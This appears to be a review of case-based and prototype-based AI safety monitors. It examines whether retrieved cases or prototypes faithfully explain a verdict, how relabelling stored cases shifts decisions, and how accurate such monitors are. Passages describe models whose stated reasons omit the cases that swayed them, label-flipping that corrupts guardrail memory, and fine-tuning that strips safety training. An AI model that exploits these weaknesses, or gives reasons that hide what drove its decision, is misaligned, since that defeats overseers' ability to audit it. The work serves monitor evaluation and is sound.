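The stored cases may well be the real reason for some wrongful blocks. The model's decisions on safe prompts almost always changed when the cases' labels did. If moderators had mislabelled the cases nearest to a safe prompt, the model would probably have blocked it, and pointing to those cases would correctly identify the mistake.

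The imbalance also matters to an operator who wants to change policy. In CaseLaw, an operator can relabel cases either to forbid something or to permit it. In Class-RAG, an operator could forbid something by relabelling safe cases as unsafe, but relabelling unsafe cases as safe would often fail to permit it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model has trouble following safe examples and leave the problem to future work.

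### Separating a case's label from its facts

A stored case could influence a language model through its label or its facts. Yao, Chen and colleagues varied the two separately in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026). The model receives numbered criteria, three past cases and a refund, warranty or claim request, which it must approve or deny with a one-sentence reason. The task does not involve judging safety, but the set-up resembles a monitor with a written policy and a case library.

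Earlier findings were mixed. Yao and colleagues cite Min and colleagues (2022), who found that random labels on the examples in a prompt often made little difference to accuracy, and Wei and colleagues (2023), who found that larger models can follow flipped labels. The most relevant earlier study is probably by Lyu and colleagues (2023), who found that models copied the labels of examples that closely resembled the new item. A monitor that retrieves nearest neighbours gives the model this kind of example.

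Yao and colleagues wrote 310 requests under paraphrased versions of nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund policy, Apple's warranty and the US tax authority's rules on penalty relief. They kept 65 close calls, which their main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, approved in one, two or three of four attempts. For each request they wrote six near-copies, changing the facts so that the policy called for approval in three and denial in the other three. Three annotators who did not know the intended answers judged 70 of the near-copies, and their consensus matched the intended answer every time.

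The model then saw three near-copies of one kind beside the request. They all carried the label APPROVE, all carried the label DENY, or had no labels. These are DeepSeek's approval rates for the original request:

| Facts of the three cases | Labelled DENY | No labels | Labelled APPROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| call for approval | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| call for denial | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |

The *label effect* is the rise in approval when the labels change from DENY to APPROVE and the facts stay the same, averaged over the two rows:

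$$L = \frac{(40.0 - 6.4) + (76.7 - 32.1)}{2} = 39.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

The *facts contrast*, which is the difference between the rows when the cases have no labels, was −23.8 points. It is negative, so cases deserving approval made the model *less* likely to approve the request beside them.

The two influences can therefore have opposite effects. DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the requests with no cases in the prompt, but only 40.0% when the prompt included three deserving cases correctly labelled APPROVE. A company that used three such cases to explain an approval would be citing something that, on average, had made approval less likely.

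### Reasons that leave the cases out

For example, in one request an Airbnb guest asks for a refund because the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering. The policy covers advertised amenities that do not work but excludes minor inconveniences. DeepSeek decided the request six times in each condition.

| Cases beside the request | Approvals out of six |
|---|---|
| none | 3 |
| weak claims, labelled DENY | 0 |
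| weak claims, labelled APPROVE | 6 |
| weak claims, no labels | 6 |
| strong claims, no labels | 0 |

The weak claims included a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side, and the strong ones included a rental with no running water. Having only ten minutes of hot water looked like a serious fault compared with the shower head, but trivial compared with having no running water.

Yao and colleagues print three of the model's stated reasons. All three apply the policy's criteria and none refers to a past case, although changing the cases had moved the result from no approvals to six. When the model approved the request alongside weak claims labelled APPROVE, one reason began, "The advertised hot water is a special amenity that does not function", and cited criterion 3 of the policy. When it denied the same request alongside unlabelled strong claims, the reason given described the problem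 as "a minor inconvenience".

Three reasons for one request are only an illustration. The prompt did not ask the model to cite cases, and the study does not count how often the reasons mentioned them. Still, in this example the cases changed the verdict and the explanation omitted them, which is the reverse of citing cases that the model did not use. To an affected user, the decision would look like an ordinary application of the policy. A record of the retrieved cases would add accurate information missing from the written reason, but it would not show in which direction each case had affected the verdict.

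### Which models follow the labels?

Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small, a medium and a large model from each of the Claude and GPT families. They also wrote a second set of near-copies, which differed from the request only on the criterion that made it a close call. The figures below are in percentage points, and those in parentheses are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

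| Model | Label effect, first set | Label effect, second set | Facts contrast, first set | Facts contrast, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | (−12.1) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | (−4.4) | (−3.6) | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
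| GPT-6.1 Terra | (+3.8) | (+2.3) | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | (−3.1) | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

DeepSeek, the two smaller Claude models and the smallest GPT model followed the labels. The study detected no positive label effect in the largest models, Opus and Sol, and with the second set Sol's verdicts shifted slightly against the labels. But an average near zero can hide effects on individual verdicts. With the second set, APPROVE labels made Opus more likely to approve 11 of the requests and less likely to approve 20.

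The facts of unlabelled cases moved all six Claude and GPT models in the wrong direction, by 13 to 41 points. This included the largest models, even though they had mostly stopped following the recorded decisions.

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may learn from a deserving case what the new request lacks, which would be a recognisable way of reasoning from cases. Or the deserving case may simply raise the standard the model applies, which would be a bias. To tell these apart, the researchers compared requests that human annotators would approve with requests that they would deny. DeepSeek's facts contrast was about 25 points in both groups, which does not favour either explanation.

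If moderation works the same way, a monitor's cases could have the opposite effect from what a reader would assume. Suppose the system retrieved three explicit death threats for the Mill Street post. "Pay the landlord a visit" might look mild beside them, so the model might let the post through. The refund study cannot show whether this happens with threats.

### Can the operator control the influence?

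Telling the model not to rely on past decisions only partly reduced their effect. DeepSeek's label effect was 39.0 points in a separate run without any such instruction. It fell to 21.8 when the prompt warned that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide, and to 29.1 when the prompt directly told the model not to rely on recorded decisions. Letting the model reason before it answered also reduced the effect only partly, from 55.1 points to 37.5 on a set of invented policies.

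How closely the cases match the request matters more. When the researchers replaced a request's own near-copies with those written for another request under the same policy, the label effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, which they could not distinguish from zero. The facts contrast also shrank, but only to −16.7. In a real library, the nearest case may be only loosely similar to the request, so labels might have much less influence than the 39.6 points measured with near-copies.

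In a more realistic test, Yao and colleagues put all 780 near-copies into a store and used a keyword search to choose three for each request. Reversing every label in the store moved DeepSeek's decisions 24.9 points towards the wrong labels, or 15.6 points when the search could not return a request's own near-copies. They detected no such shift in Opus or Sol. But when shown correctly labelled cases from the store, both models agreed with the human annotators less often than when shown no cases, by 19.7 points for Opus and 15.4 for Sol.

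The study's choice of close calls probably does not explain the label effect. Only 24 of the 65 requests remained close calls when DeepSeek decided them another 34 times. The label effect was 35.1 points on those 24 and 41.5 on the rest, so the labels also changed decisions that DeepSeek had seemed to make fairly consistently. There are better reasons to be cautious about applying the results to safety. The researchers wrote the requests and cases with an AI assistant, and chose requests that were difficult for DeepSeek in particular. Developers also train models specifically to recognise dangerous content, so a model may be less likely to follow a "safe" label on a threat than an APPROVE label on a weak refund claim.

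DeepSeek did resemble Class-RAG in being influenced more by labels favouring refusal than by labels favouring permission. When the cases' facts warranted approval, DENY labels lowered its approval rate by 28.2 points compared with unlabelled cases, while APPROVE labels raised it by 5.4. When the facts warranted denial, DENY labels lowered the rate by 26.4 points and APPROVE labels raised it by 18.2.

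### How newer guardrails use past cases

Several newer guardrails put material from past cases into the prompt in other forms. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes one for images. Each stored case, or precedent, contains an image, a caption, a label, the policy in question and a rationale. The model writes the rationale for its own prediction, and the system keeps the case only if the prediction is correct. If it is wrong, the model criticises and revises its caption and tries again. Yang and colleagues found that rationales written this way contained fewer invented details than rationales written to fit a given label, as Class-RAG's explanations are.

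For a new image, the system retrieves the most similar case and puts its policy and rationale, but not the label itself, into the prompt. The model must then judge whether the new image contains content related to that policy. The case therefore serves as an example and also determines which rule the model applies. If an image of a hateful symbol most resembled a case about drugs, the model would have to judge whether the image contained content related to illegal activity.

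Yang and colleagues tested how much each part of the case contributes. Leaving out either the policy or the rationale lowered F1, a score that combines how much unsafe material a monitor catches with how often its alarms are right, by about two points. Replacing the retrieved case with random examples lowered it from 61.3 to 33.6. These results show that the content of the cases affects the model's overall performance. The paper also includes some images whose verdicts changed when the model received the retrieved case. These comparisons test whether removing the case changes a single verdict, but the researchers selected the images to illustrate the method, so they do not show how often verdicts change.

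*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) moves further from stored cases by condensing each harmful request and a similar harmless one into a single entry, which contains the conditions for blocking a request and for permitting one. The system files entries by attack technique, such as persuasion or role play, so one entry can cover many topics. For each new request, it retrieves the closest entries, and a language model discards those that do not apply. The guard, another language model call, then decides with the remaining entries in its prompt.

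The guard gives its verdict before its reasoning, as in Class-RAG's training, and it is not instructed to name the entries it used. An operator could still show a user which entries the guard received. Because the entries contain written conditions, they would give the user more to contest than a case alone would, but there would be no evidence that any one entry decided the verdict.

Choi and colleagues ran the guard with and without its memory. The memory reduced false refusals from 16.0% to 9.1% on a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and hardly changed the share of harmful prompts blocked. Wrong entries that called for blocking harmless requests could raise false refusals considerably, while those that called for permitting harmful requests had little effect. Class-RAG showed the same imbalance with a different model and a different kind of memory.

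*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as sending messages or handling private data. The guardrail learns from users' reports of its mistakes. Its prompt can include similar past cases with their outcomes, broad policies that a language model derived from the reports, and narrower rules for situations where similar cases had opposite outcomes.

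A broad policy enters the prompt only when enough evidence supports it. If *s* reports agree with the policy and *c* contradict it, its confidence score is

$$\text{Conf} = Q_{0.05}\big(\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+c)\big)$$

This is a cautious estimate of how often the policy is right: given the reports, and assuming no prior view either way, there is a 95% chance that the true rate is higher. With $s$ supporting reports and no contradicting ones, the formula reduces to $0.05^{1/(s+1)}$, which gives 0.549 for four reports and 0.607 for five. The threshold is 0.55, so the policy enters the prompt after the fifth report. This matters for an explanation because a policy below the threshold cannot have influenced the verdict through the prompt.

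LiSA also reverses Class-RAG's order by requiring the model to mark each retrieved item as "apply", "skip", "override" or "uncertain" before it gives a label. The model must then decide using only the items that survive this step. Because the marked list exists before the verdict, it can influence the verdict, which makes it a better candidate for a faithful explanation than a citation added afterwards. However, the model could still mark a case "apply" and then decide on other grounds.

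Kim and colleagues did not check for this. Their tests measure average performance across three benchmarks. F1 fell from 0.962 to 0.931 when they removed the narrower rules, and to 0.917 when they instead flipped the labels on 20% of the users' reports. So the recorded outcomes affect the system's average performance, but the tests do not show whether the items the model marked "apply" influenced a particular verdict more than those it marked "skip".

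### Testing the cases behind one verdict

An operator or auditor with access to the model could find out by running the relabelling test on the retrieved cases, first one at a time and then in combination. Four cases with two possible labels give 16 combinations, so a complete test takes 15 extra runs. The test is more informative with a monitor like Class-RAG because it outputs a probability. If the Mill Street post originally scored 0.93 for "unsafe", a drop to 0.91 after relabelling the cited case would show that the case's label had little influence, while a drop to 0.40 would show that it had a lot.

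Testers need to run repeated trials on models whose answers vary from run to run. DeepSeek approved the hot-water request in three of six attempts with no cases, so one changed verdict might be chance. Testers also need to vary the order of the cases, since Lu and colleagues note that language models' judgements are sensitive to the position of information in a prompt. If a tester relabels a threat as "safe" but leaves a stored rationale explaining why it is dangerous, the model receives conflicting signals. Chen and colleagues avoided this by deleting the explanations. In the image guardrail, the label is not in the prompt, so a tester would have to rewrite the rationale itself.

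Relabelling the cases also needs to be combined with removing or replacing them. Replacing the second set of refund cases with cases whose facts called for the opposite decision moved Claude Opus 5.5's approval rate by 40.5 points. A relabelling test on the same set would have shown an average effect of less than four points, which could suggest that the cases hardly mattered.

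## Do prototypes and examples found afterwards point to what mattered?

Prototypes only partly show what mattered to a decision, and training examples found afterwards often do not show it. A prototype network computes its verdict from similarity scores, but the example shown to the user may be a poor guide to what the network compared. Influence estimates are used after a verdict to identify the training examples responsible for it, but in recent tests on large language models they often picked the wrong ones.

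### How a prototype network decides

A prototype network scores how similar each new item is to every prototype. It multiplies the scores by learned weights, adds up the results for each label and picks the label with the highest total. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented classifier for two kinds of penguin. The classifier follows the design of ProtoPNet, a widely adopted image classifier from 2019.

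| Prototype | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" | Score, image 1 | Score, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For image 1, "royal" gets 115 points and "emperor" 47. ProtoPNet explains a verdict by showing the prototypes with the highest scores. If it shows only one, the explanation is that the bird has a royal penguin's beak. Image 2 has the same top prototype with the same score, but the verdict is "emperor", with 137 points.

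The full list of scores and weights is faithful, because anyone can repeat the sum. A shortened list has the same weakness as showing only a few of the cases that voted. Soria and colleagues calculated how many top prototypes an explanation must include to ensure that the remaining scores cannot change the verdict. Their networks started with ten prototypes for each label. On average, an explanation needed 9 prototypes for handwritten digits, 25 for car models, 41 for a set of ten everyday objects and animals, and 239 for bird species.

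This is a strict standard, since it allows for combinations of scores that real images might never produce. It also matters less for a safety monitor with two labels and ten prototypes, because the operator could show all ten. The calculation also showed that wrong verdicts needed longer explanations than correct ones (141 prototypes against 12 for the car models), so a reviewer might treat a long list as a warning that the verdict may be wrong.

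### Does the displayed text match the prototype?

A learned prototype is a list of numbers, so the operator has to show something readable in its place. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) presents two ways to do this for Proto-Trex, which adds ten prototypes to a language model that classifies text.

Some versions of Proto-Trex have prototypes that represent whole comments. Late in training, the researchers replaced each of these with the embedding of the nearest training example, then retrained the final weights. The user therefore sees the same comment that the network compares with the new post. Other versions have prototypes that represent a few words. Replacing these worked badly, so the researchers left them unchanged and displayed the nearest training text. The score still comes from the prototype, but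 the displayed text only approximates it, and the user cannot tell how closely.

They tested both kinds on the Jigsaw dataset, a public collection of toxic comments. The table gives the accuracy of each language model with and without the prototypes.

| Language model | What a prototype represents | Without prototypes | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | a whole comment | 84.4% | 73.2% |
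| CLIP | a whole comment | 80.8% | 67.8% |
| BERT | a few words | 76.9% | 79.4% |
| GPT-2 | a few words | 81.6% | 84.1% |
| DistilBERT | a few words | 81.6% | 83.4% |

The two networks that display exactly what they compare lost 11 and 13 points of accuracy, while the three that display an approximation gained about two. Friedrich and colleagues attribute part of the loss to replacing the prototypes. The results suggest that exact explanations may reduce accuracy, but five models that also differ in other ways are not enough to establish this.

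A user who sees only the texts can also misjudge which prototype mattered most, because a prototype's contribution depends on its weight as well as its similarity. In one example, Proto-Trex classified the restaurant review "I really like the good food and kind service here". The prototype that contributed most was "Oliver Rocks! Great hidden gem in the middle of Mandalay!", with a similarity of only 0.52 but a weight of 8.07. A prototype about good food and service had a similarity of 0.90 but a weight of only 1.21, so it contributed about a quarter as much. Most readers would probably guess that the more similar prototype mattered more.

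Friedrich and colleagues also ran a removal test, on film reviews rather than toxic comments. For each review, they deleted the prototype that had contributed most and classified the review again. SBERT's accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, and GPT-2's from 85% to 50%, about chance level. They take this to confirm that the prototypes are faithful. The results confirm that the top prototype's score had a large effect, but the researchers did not test the displayed text. GPT-2's prototypes are the kind that represent a few words, so the researchers deleted a list of numbers that the displayed text only stood in for.

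### Which part of an image matched?

For images, ProtoPNet also highlights the region that supposedly matched the prototype. The network converts the image into a coarse grid and compares the prototype with the numbers in each cell. It then stretches the grid of similarity scores over the original picture to make the highlight. This assumes that each cell describes the part of the picture beneath it.

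*Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption does not hold in general. In the networks that ProtoPNet usually builds on, each cell of the grid draws on the whole image after a few layers. The paper's counterexample is an image of nine pixels in which only the top left one is lit. After two simple layers, the signal ends up in the bottom right cell. The stretched map therefore highlights the bottom right of the image, although only the top left pixel had any effect.

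They call an explanation faithful only if it satisfies a set of axioms. The "dummy" axiom requires that a pixel with no effect get no credit, "sensitivity" requires that a pixel that changes the result get some, and "completeness" requires that the credits add up to the change in the result. ProtoPNet's highlighted regions violate all three. Its final step, which adds up the weighted scores, satisfies the axioms if the designers remove a logarithm that ProtoPNet applies to the distances beforehand.

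Their fix, ProtoPFaith, replaces the stretched map with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. An exact calculation would hide the pixels in every possible combination and credit each pixel with its average effect on the similarity score. That would take far too many runs, so ProtoPFaith approximates the values.

To compare the two methods, Wolf and colleagues took the training image behind each prototype and deleted the pixels that each map ranked highest. If a map is right, the image should quickly stop resembling the prototype. For a network that recognises birds, the original maps scored 0.0004 on their measure of this change, and the repaired maps scored 3.7. The repaired maps scored more than a thousand times higher in every experiment.

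The repaired maps are harder to read because they often cover most of the bird and much of the background, rather than a neat patch. On chest X-rays, they showed that the prototypes for pneumonia had captured general anatomy, such as the heart and spine. Such a map gives a doctor little useful information, but the neat patch was wrong. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) notes that two later designs, ProtoPool and PIPNet, use the same stretching method. An image monitor built on either design could direct a user to the wrong part of a blocked photograph, and *Birds look like cars* (2025) warns that someone could also manipulate such explanations deliberately.

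### What an influence estimate calculates

Most classifiers have neither prototypes nor a vote. If the Mill Street monitor were one of these, the best way to find out whether a training example mattered would be to retrain the model without it and see whether the verdict changed. Doing this for every example and every verdict would cost far too much. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, give the standard formula:

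$$\mathcal{I}(z_{\text{test}}, z_k) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_k)$$

Here $z_k$ is a training example, $z_{\text{test}}$ is the new post with its verdict, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L$ measures how badly the model predicts a label.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last term gives the direction in which the training example pushes the parameters. The Hessian, $H$, is a table of how the loss curves, and its inverse, $H^{-1}$, converts that push into an estimate of how far the parameters would move if the example counted slightly more in training. The first term gives the effect of that movement on the model's verdict on the new post. A large negative result means that extra weight on the example would make the model more confident in its verdict, so the example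 supported the verdict.

The result only approximates retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which extended the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, explains that the formula considers an infinitesimal change in an example's weight, not its complete removal. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is hard to establish for a fine-tuned language model.

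The Hessian causes the most trouble. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so nobody can compute it in full for a large model. Researchers approximate it and add a small constant, called damping, to stabilize the calculation. Li and colleagues show that in large models the damping can outweigh the rest of the approximation. The formula then measures little more than whether two examples push the parameters in similar directions.

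They also argue that changes in parameters are a poor measure of changes in behaviour. They fine-tuned the chatbot Llama 2 on harmless examples and, separately, on harmful ones. The parameters moved the same distance both times (0.13), but the first model complied with 0.5% of harmful requests and the second with 91%. The formula accounts for the direction of the movement as well as its size, which weakens this evidence against it.

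Another method fits a second, simpler model that imitates the monitor using a weighted sum of similarities to training examples. The examples with the largest weights serve as the explanation. Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, point out that the explanation is unfaithful whenever the two models give different answers. An operator can check this for each item. Disagreements become common if the second model is limited to a few examples. Training both models together reduced disagreements on four small datasets, none of which contained text. But two models can give the same answer for different reasons, so agreement is necessary but doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful.

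### Tests on large language models

Li and colleagues ran the test closest to safety monitoring. They fine-tuned chatbots on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, which undid their safety training. For each harmful answer a chatbot then gave, they checked whether the training example with the highest estimated influence was harmful. The table gives the share of correct picks when 8% of the training examples were harmful.

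| Method | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate without the Hessian | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Influence estimate, LiSSA | 0.3% | 21.2% |
| Influence estimate, DataInf | 7.3% | 10.0% |
| Similarity of the model's internal states | 97.7% | 96.0% |

None of the influence estimates beat chance on Llama 2, since picking examples at random would have been right about 8% of the time. For an answer about insider trading, DataInf picked an example about recycling paper, and the other two estimates picked one about linear regression. The similarity method, which compares the model's internal numbers for the answer and each example, picked instructions for stealing someone's identity.

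The model fine-tuned only on harmless examples stayed safe, so the harmful examples as a group were responsible. But the test does not show that the particular example picked by the similarity method caused the answer, since a method that looks for similar texts will naturally match a harmful answer with a harmful example.

Later studies are less one-sided. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on three tasks, including filtering toxic and biased training data. No method was best on all three, and simpler baselines sometimes did about as well. The results also depended on the details of each test.

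Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, investigated why the estimates fail. They taught a language model invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that only certain training documents could have been the source. An influence method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when there was one document per fact, but fewer than 10% when there were 50 differently worded documents per fact. EK-FAC, another influence method, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the question reduced TRAK's success to almost zero. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, helped by the functions' unusual names.

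Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging. Only a few words in each document stated the fact, but the methods averaged over the whole text. The standard loss made this worse because it gives little weight to words that the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.99, the loss multiplies that word's signal by 0.01, even if the word states the fact. They removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods.

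They also tested the new loss on real facts by deleting the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining the model. Accuracy on those facts fell by 8% with the standard loss and by 40% with the new one. So better estimates are possible, but Yu and colleagues still advise caution in real-world use. A moderation training set may contain hundreds of differently worded threats, and this kind of rewording caused the most trouble in their tests. The averaging problem may be smaller in a classifier that learns only a one-word verdict for each post.

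Different methods also give different explanations of the same output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models. The methods belonged to four families, based on gradients (the terms marked $\nabla$ in the formula), the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, and shared words. The study tested how often one method's scores could predict which of two random training examples another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between the embedding and shared-word methods.

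An operator could therefore show the resident of Mill Street quite different "responsible" examples depending on the method. Schoenegger and Roth did not test which method was right, and they studied text generation, so the methods might agree more on a simple classifier. They also observed that several methods placed refusals of unsafe requests close to statements about the date the model's knowledge ends. A user who asked why a chatbot had refused a request might be shown an example about dates.

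Full retraining would settle such disagreements, but researchers seldom do it at scale. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls it intractable in most practical settings and relies mainly on a test that needs less compute, which trains the model further on the chosen examples and measures the effect. It checked this test against full retraining for four samples.

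### Removing training examples to flip a verdict

Su and colleagues ran a large removal test on the classifiers in their wrapper boxes. For each item, a method had to find a set of training examples whose removal would change the verdict. The researchers then removed the set and retrained the classifier to check whether the verdict changed. They compared their own search with two algorithms based on influence estimates by Yang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind the image guardrail. These algorithms work only with simple linear classifiers, so Su and colleagues applied them to a logistic regression. As in their accuracy tests, the two tasks were detecting toxic language (the ToxiGen dataset) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (E-SNLI).

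| Classifier and method | ToxiGen: set proposed | ToxiGen: verdict flipped | ToxiGen: median set | E-SNLI: set proposed | E-SNLI: verdict flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, faster influence algorithm | 27.5% | 27.1% | 51 | 89.8% | 0.4% |
| Logistic regression, slower influence algorithm | 27.5% | 26.5% | 33 | 89.8% | 0.1% |
| Decision tree, search | 12.0% | 12.0% | 24 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
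| Clustering, search | 100% | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours, search | 100% | 100% | 211 | 100% | 100% |

The influence algorithms returned a set for only about a quarter of the ToxiGen statements, but nearly all of those sets worked. They returned a set for nine in ten E-SNLI items, but almost none of those worked.

Su and colleagues suspect that uneven labels caused the failure on ToxiGen, where benign statements outnumber toxic ones three to one. The algorithms propose a set only if they expect its removal to change the label's probability by more than a threshold. In the original study, the algorithms also proposed few sets for two datasets with very uneven labels, and its authors lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 for one of them. Su and colleagues kept 0.5 for ToxiGen, so a lower threshold might have helped. On E-SNLI, the likely cause is that the threshold was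 designed for two labels, and this dataset has three. The prediction is the most probable of the three, so a change larger than the threshold does not mean that another label has become the most probable.

Nearest-neighbour voting flipped every verdict, but the comparison favours it. Its search removes neighbours that share the verdict's label, nearest first, and checks the result until the verdict changes. This is bound to succeed, because eventually only cases with other labels remain. The influence algorithms, by contrast, have to predict the flip in advance. The perfect score shows that a vote is easy to test by trial and error, not that it explains a neural network better. Clustering scored just as well, but typically only after removing more than nine-tenths of the ToxiGen training set. The decision tree did badly because its search could remove only the examples in one leaf.

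The embeddings also stayed fixed when the researchers removed examples and retrained the simple classifier on top. The neural network had learned those embeddings from all the training examples, including the removed ones. The test therefore shows which examples the vote depended on, but not what the whole system would have decided if it had never seen them, because the network might then have embedded every post differently.

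### What the operator could tell the resident

Of these methods, only a prototype network can support a definite statement about why it reached a verdict. If the operator has replaced each prototype with a real training example, it could tell the resident of Mill Street, "Your post's similarity to this earlier threat added more to the 'unsafe' total than its similarity to any other prototype." That would be true, although it would not explain why the network scored the two posts as similar. If the displayed text is only the closest match to a hidden prototype, the operator should call it an approximation. To say the same about a highlighted region of an image, the operator would first need to show that removing the region lowers the score.

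An influence estimate justifies only a weaker statement, that certain training examples may have contributed. An operator could strengthen it by using the estimate to choose a group of suspect examples, retraining the monitor without them and classifying the post again. This is practical if the monitor learned its task by fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. The operator would have to retrain several times, because chance differences between runs can change a borderline verdict. As a control, it should also retrain the monitor without random groups of the same size. If the post stayed blocked without the suspect examples, the operator could not claim that the verdict depended on them.

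## Is a monitor that decides by stored cases as accurate as other monitors?

A monitor that decides by stored cases can be about as accurate as one that does not, but only if its case library suits the content it receives. With a large, balanced library of relevant cases, such monitors have matched or beaten ordinary classifiers in several tests, most run by the monitors' developers. They do much worse with a small or unbalanced library. A monitor's average score can also be good even when it catches a smaller share of unsafe items.

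### Accuracy and recall

Wrapper boxes allow the cleanest comparison because the case-based classifier and the neural network use the same embeddings. Su and colleagues tested three networks, each combined with three simple classifiers, on the toxic-language dataset ToxiGen. All nine combinations stayed within one percentage point of the original network's accuracy.

Two other measures moved much further. Recall is the share of toxic statements that the monitor catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right. These are the results for DeBERTa, the most accurate of the three networks:

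| Classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa alone | 82.8% | 70.5% | 73.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 75.5% | 68.3% |
| Decision tree | 82.6% | 76.1% | 62.1% |
| Clustering | 82.2% | 71.1% | 69.4% |

Recall fell by 5.63 points with nearest neighbours and by 11.87 with the decision tree. Out of 1,000 toxic statements, the network alone would catch about 739 and the tree about 621. With a second network, BART, the tree lowered recall by 9.86 points. With the third, Flan-T5, no measure changed significantly, so deciding by cases does not always lower recall.

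These losses barely show in accuracy because ToxiGen has about three benign statements for every toxic one. The tree missed more toxic statements but wrongly flagged fewer benign ones, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. A classifier that never flagged anything would be about 75% accurate on this data, and 99% accurate on a platform where one post in a hundred is unsafe. Operators run a safety monitor to catch unsafe items, so recall is more informative than accuracy. They still need to check precision, which falls when the monitor blocks harmless posts.

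Some of the lost recall may come from the voting rule rather than the use of cases. The nearest-neighbour version classifies a statement as toxic when at least three of its five neighbours are toxic. An operator could lower the threshold to two, which would catch more toxic statements but raise more false alarms. Su and colleagues did not try this. But F1, which balances precision against recall, fell by only 0.45 points for nearest neighbours, so a different threshold might recover most of the lost recall. The decision tree's F1 fell by 4.07 points, which looks more like a real loss of ability to tell toxic statements from non-toxic ones.

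### After a policy change

Stored cases should have the biggest advantage when the rules change, because the operator can relabel cases without retraining a model. Chen and colleagues estimate that an update to Class-RAG's library takes effect within minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining.

Lu and colleagues tested this with CaseLaw on 5,000 posts about hostility between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four risk levels. Their policy revision added exemptions, such as one for posts that only give legal information, and changed a fifth of the labels. The table gives precision and recall averaged over the four levels.

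| Monitor | Precision, before and after | Recall, before and after | Update for the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% → 82.9% | 83.9% → 82.8% | affected cases relabelled |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% → 66.0% | 78.6% → 66.1% | not stated |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2% → 65.1% | 76.6% → 65.6% | not stated |
| Language model with fixed cases | 64.9% → 54.1% | 64.9% → 53.8% | none, by design |
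| Llama Guard, Meta's general safety classifier | 58.8% → 50.3% | 58.8% → 50.1% | none stated |
| Language model with written policy only | 49.8% → 45.9% | 49.8% → 46.1% | unclear whether the prompt gave the exemptions |

CaseLaw's lead over Class-RAG grew from about five points before the policy change to about 17 after it. The 17-point lead is a fair measure only if Lu and colleagues also relabelled Class-RAG's library. They describe that library as editable but do not say whether they edited it or retrained the fine-tuned models on the new labels.

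A rough calculation suggests that the baselines hardly adapted to the changed labels. Class-RAG's original recall was 78.6%. If it had kept giving the same verdicts, it would still be right on 78.6% of the four-fifths of posts whose labels had not changed, which is 62.9% of all posts. On the remaining fifth, its old correct verdicts would now be wrong, and its old mistakes would add at most 4.3 points if they all became right. Its new score would therefore be between 62.9% and 67.2%, and it actually scored 66.1%. The other four baselines also fall within their calculated ranges. The calculation is only a guide because it treats average recall as accuracy, but CaseLaw's 82.8% is far above its range of 67.1% to 70.3%.

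The experiment is therefore good evidence that relabelling works for CaseLaw, but weak evidence that it would work less well for the other monitors. The exemptions all lower a post's risk level, and Class-RAG seldom changed an "unsafe" verdict when its stored labels changed to "safe", which is a separate reason to expect it to do poorly. A fine-tuned model might well match CaseLaw's accuracy if its operator retrained it on the 40,000 relabelled training posts, and CaseLaw's advantage would then be speed and cost.

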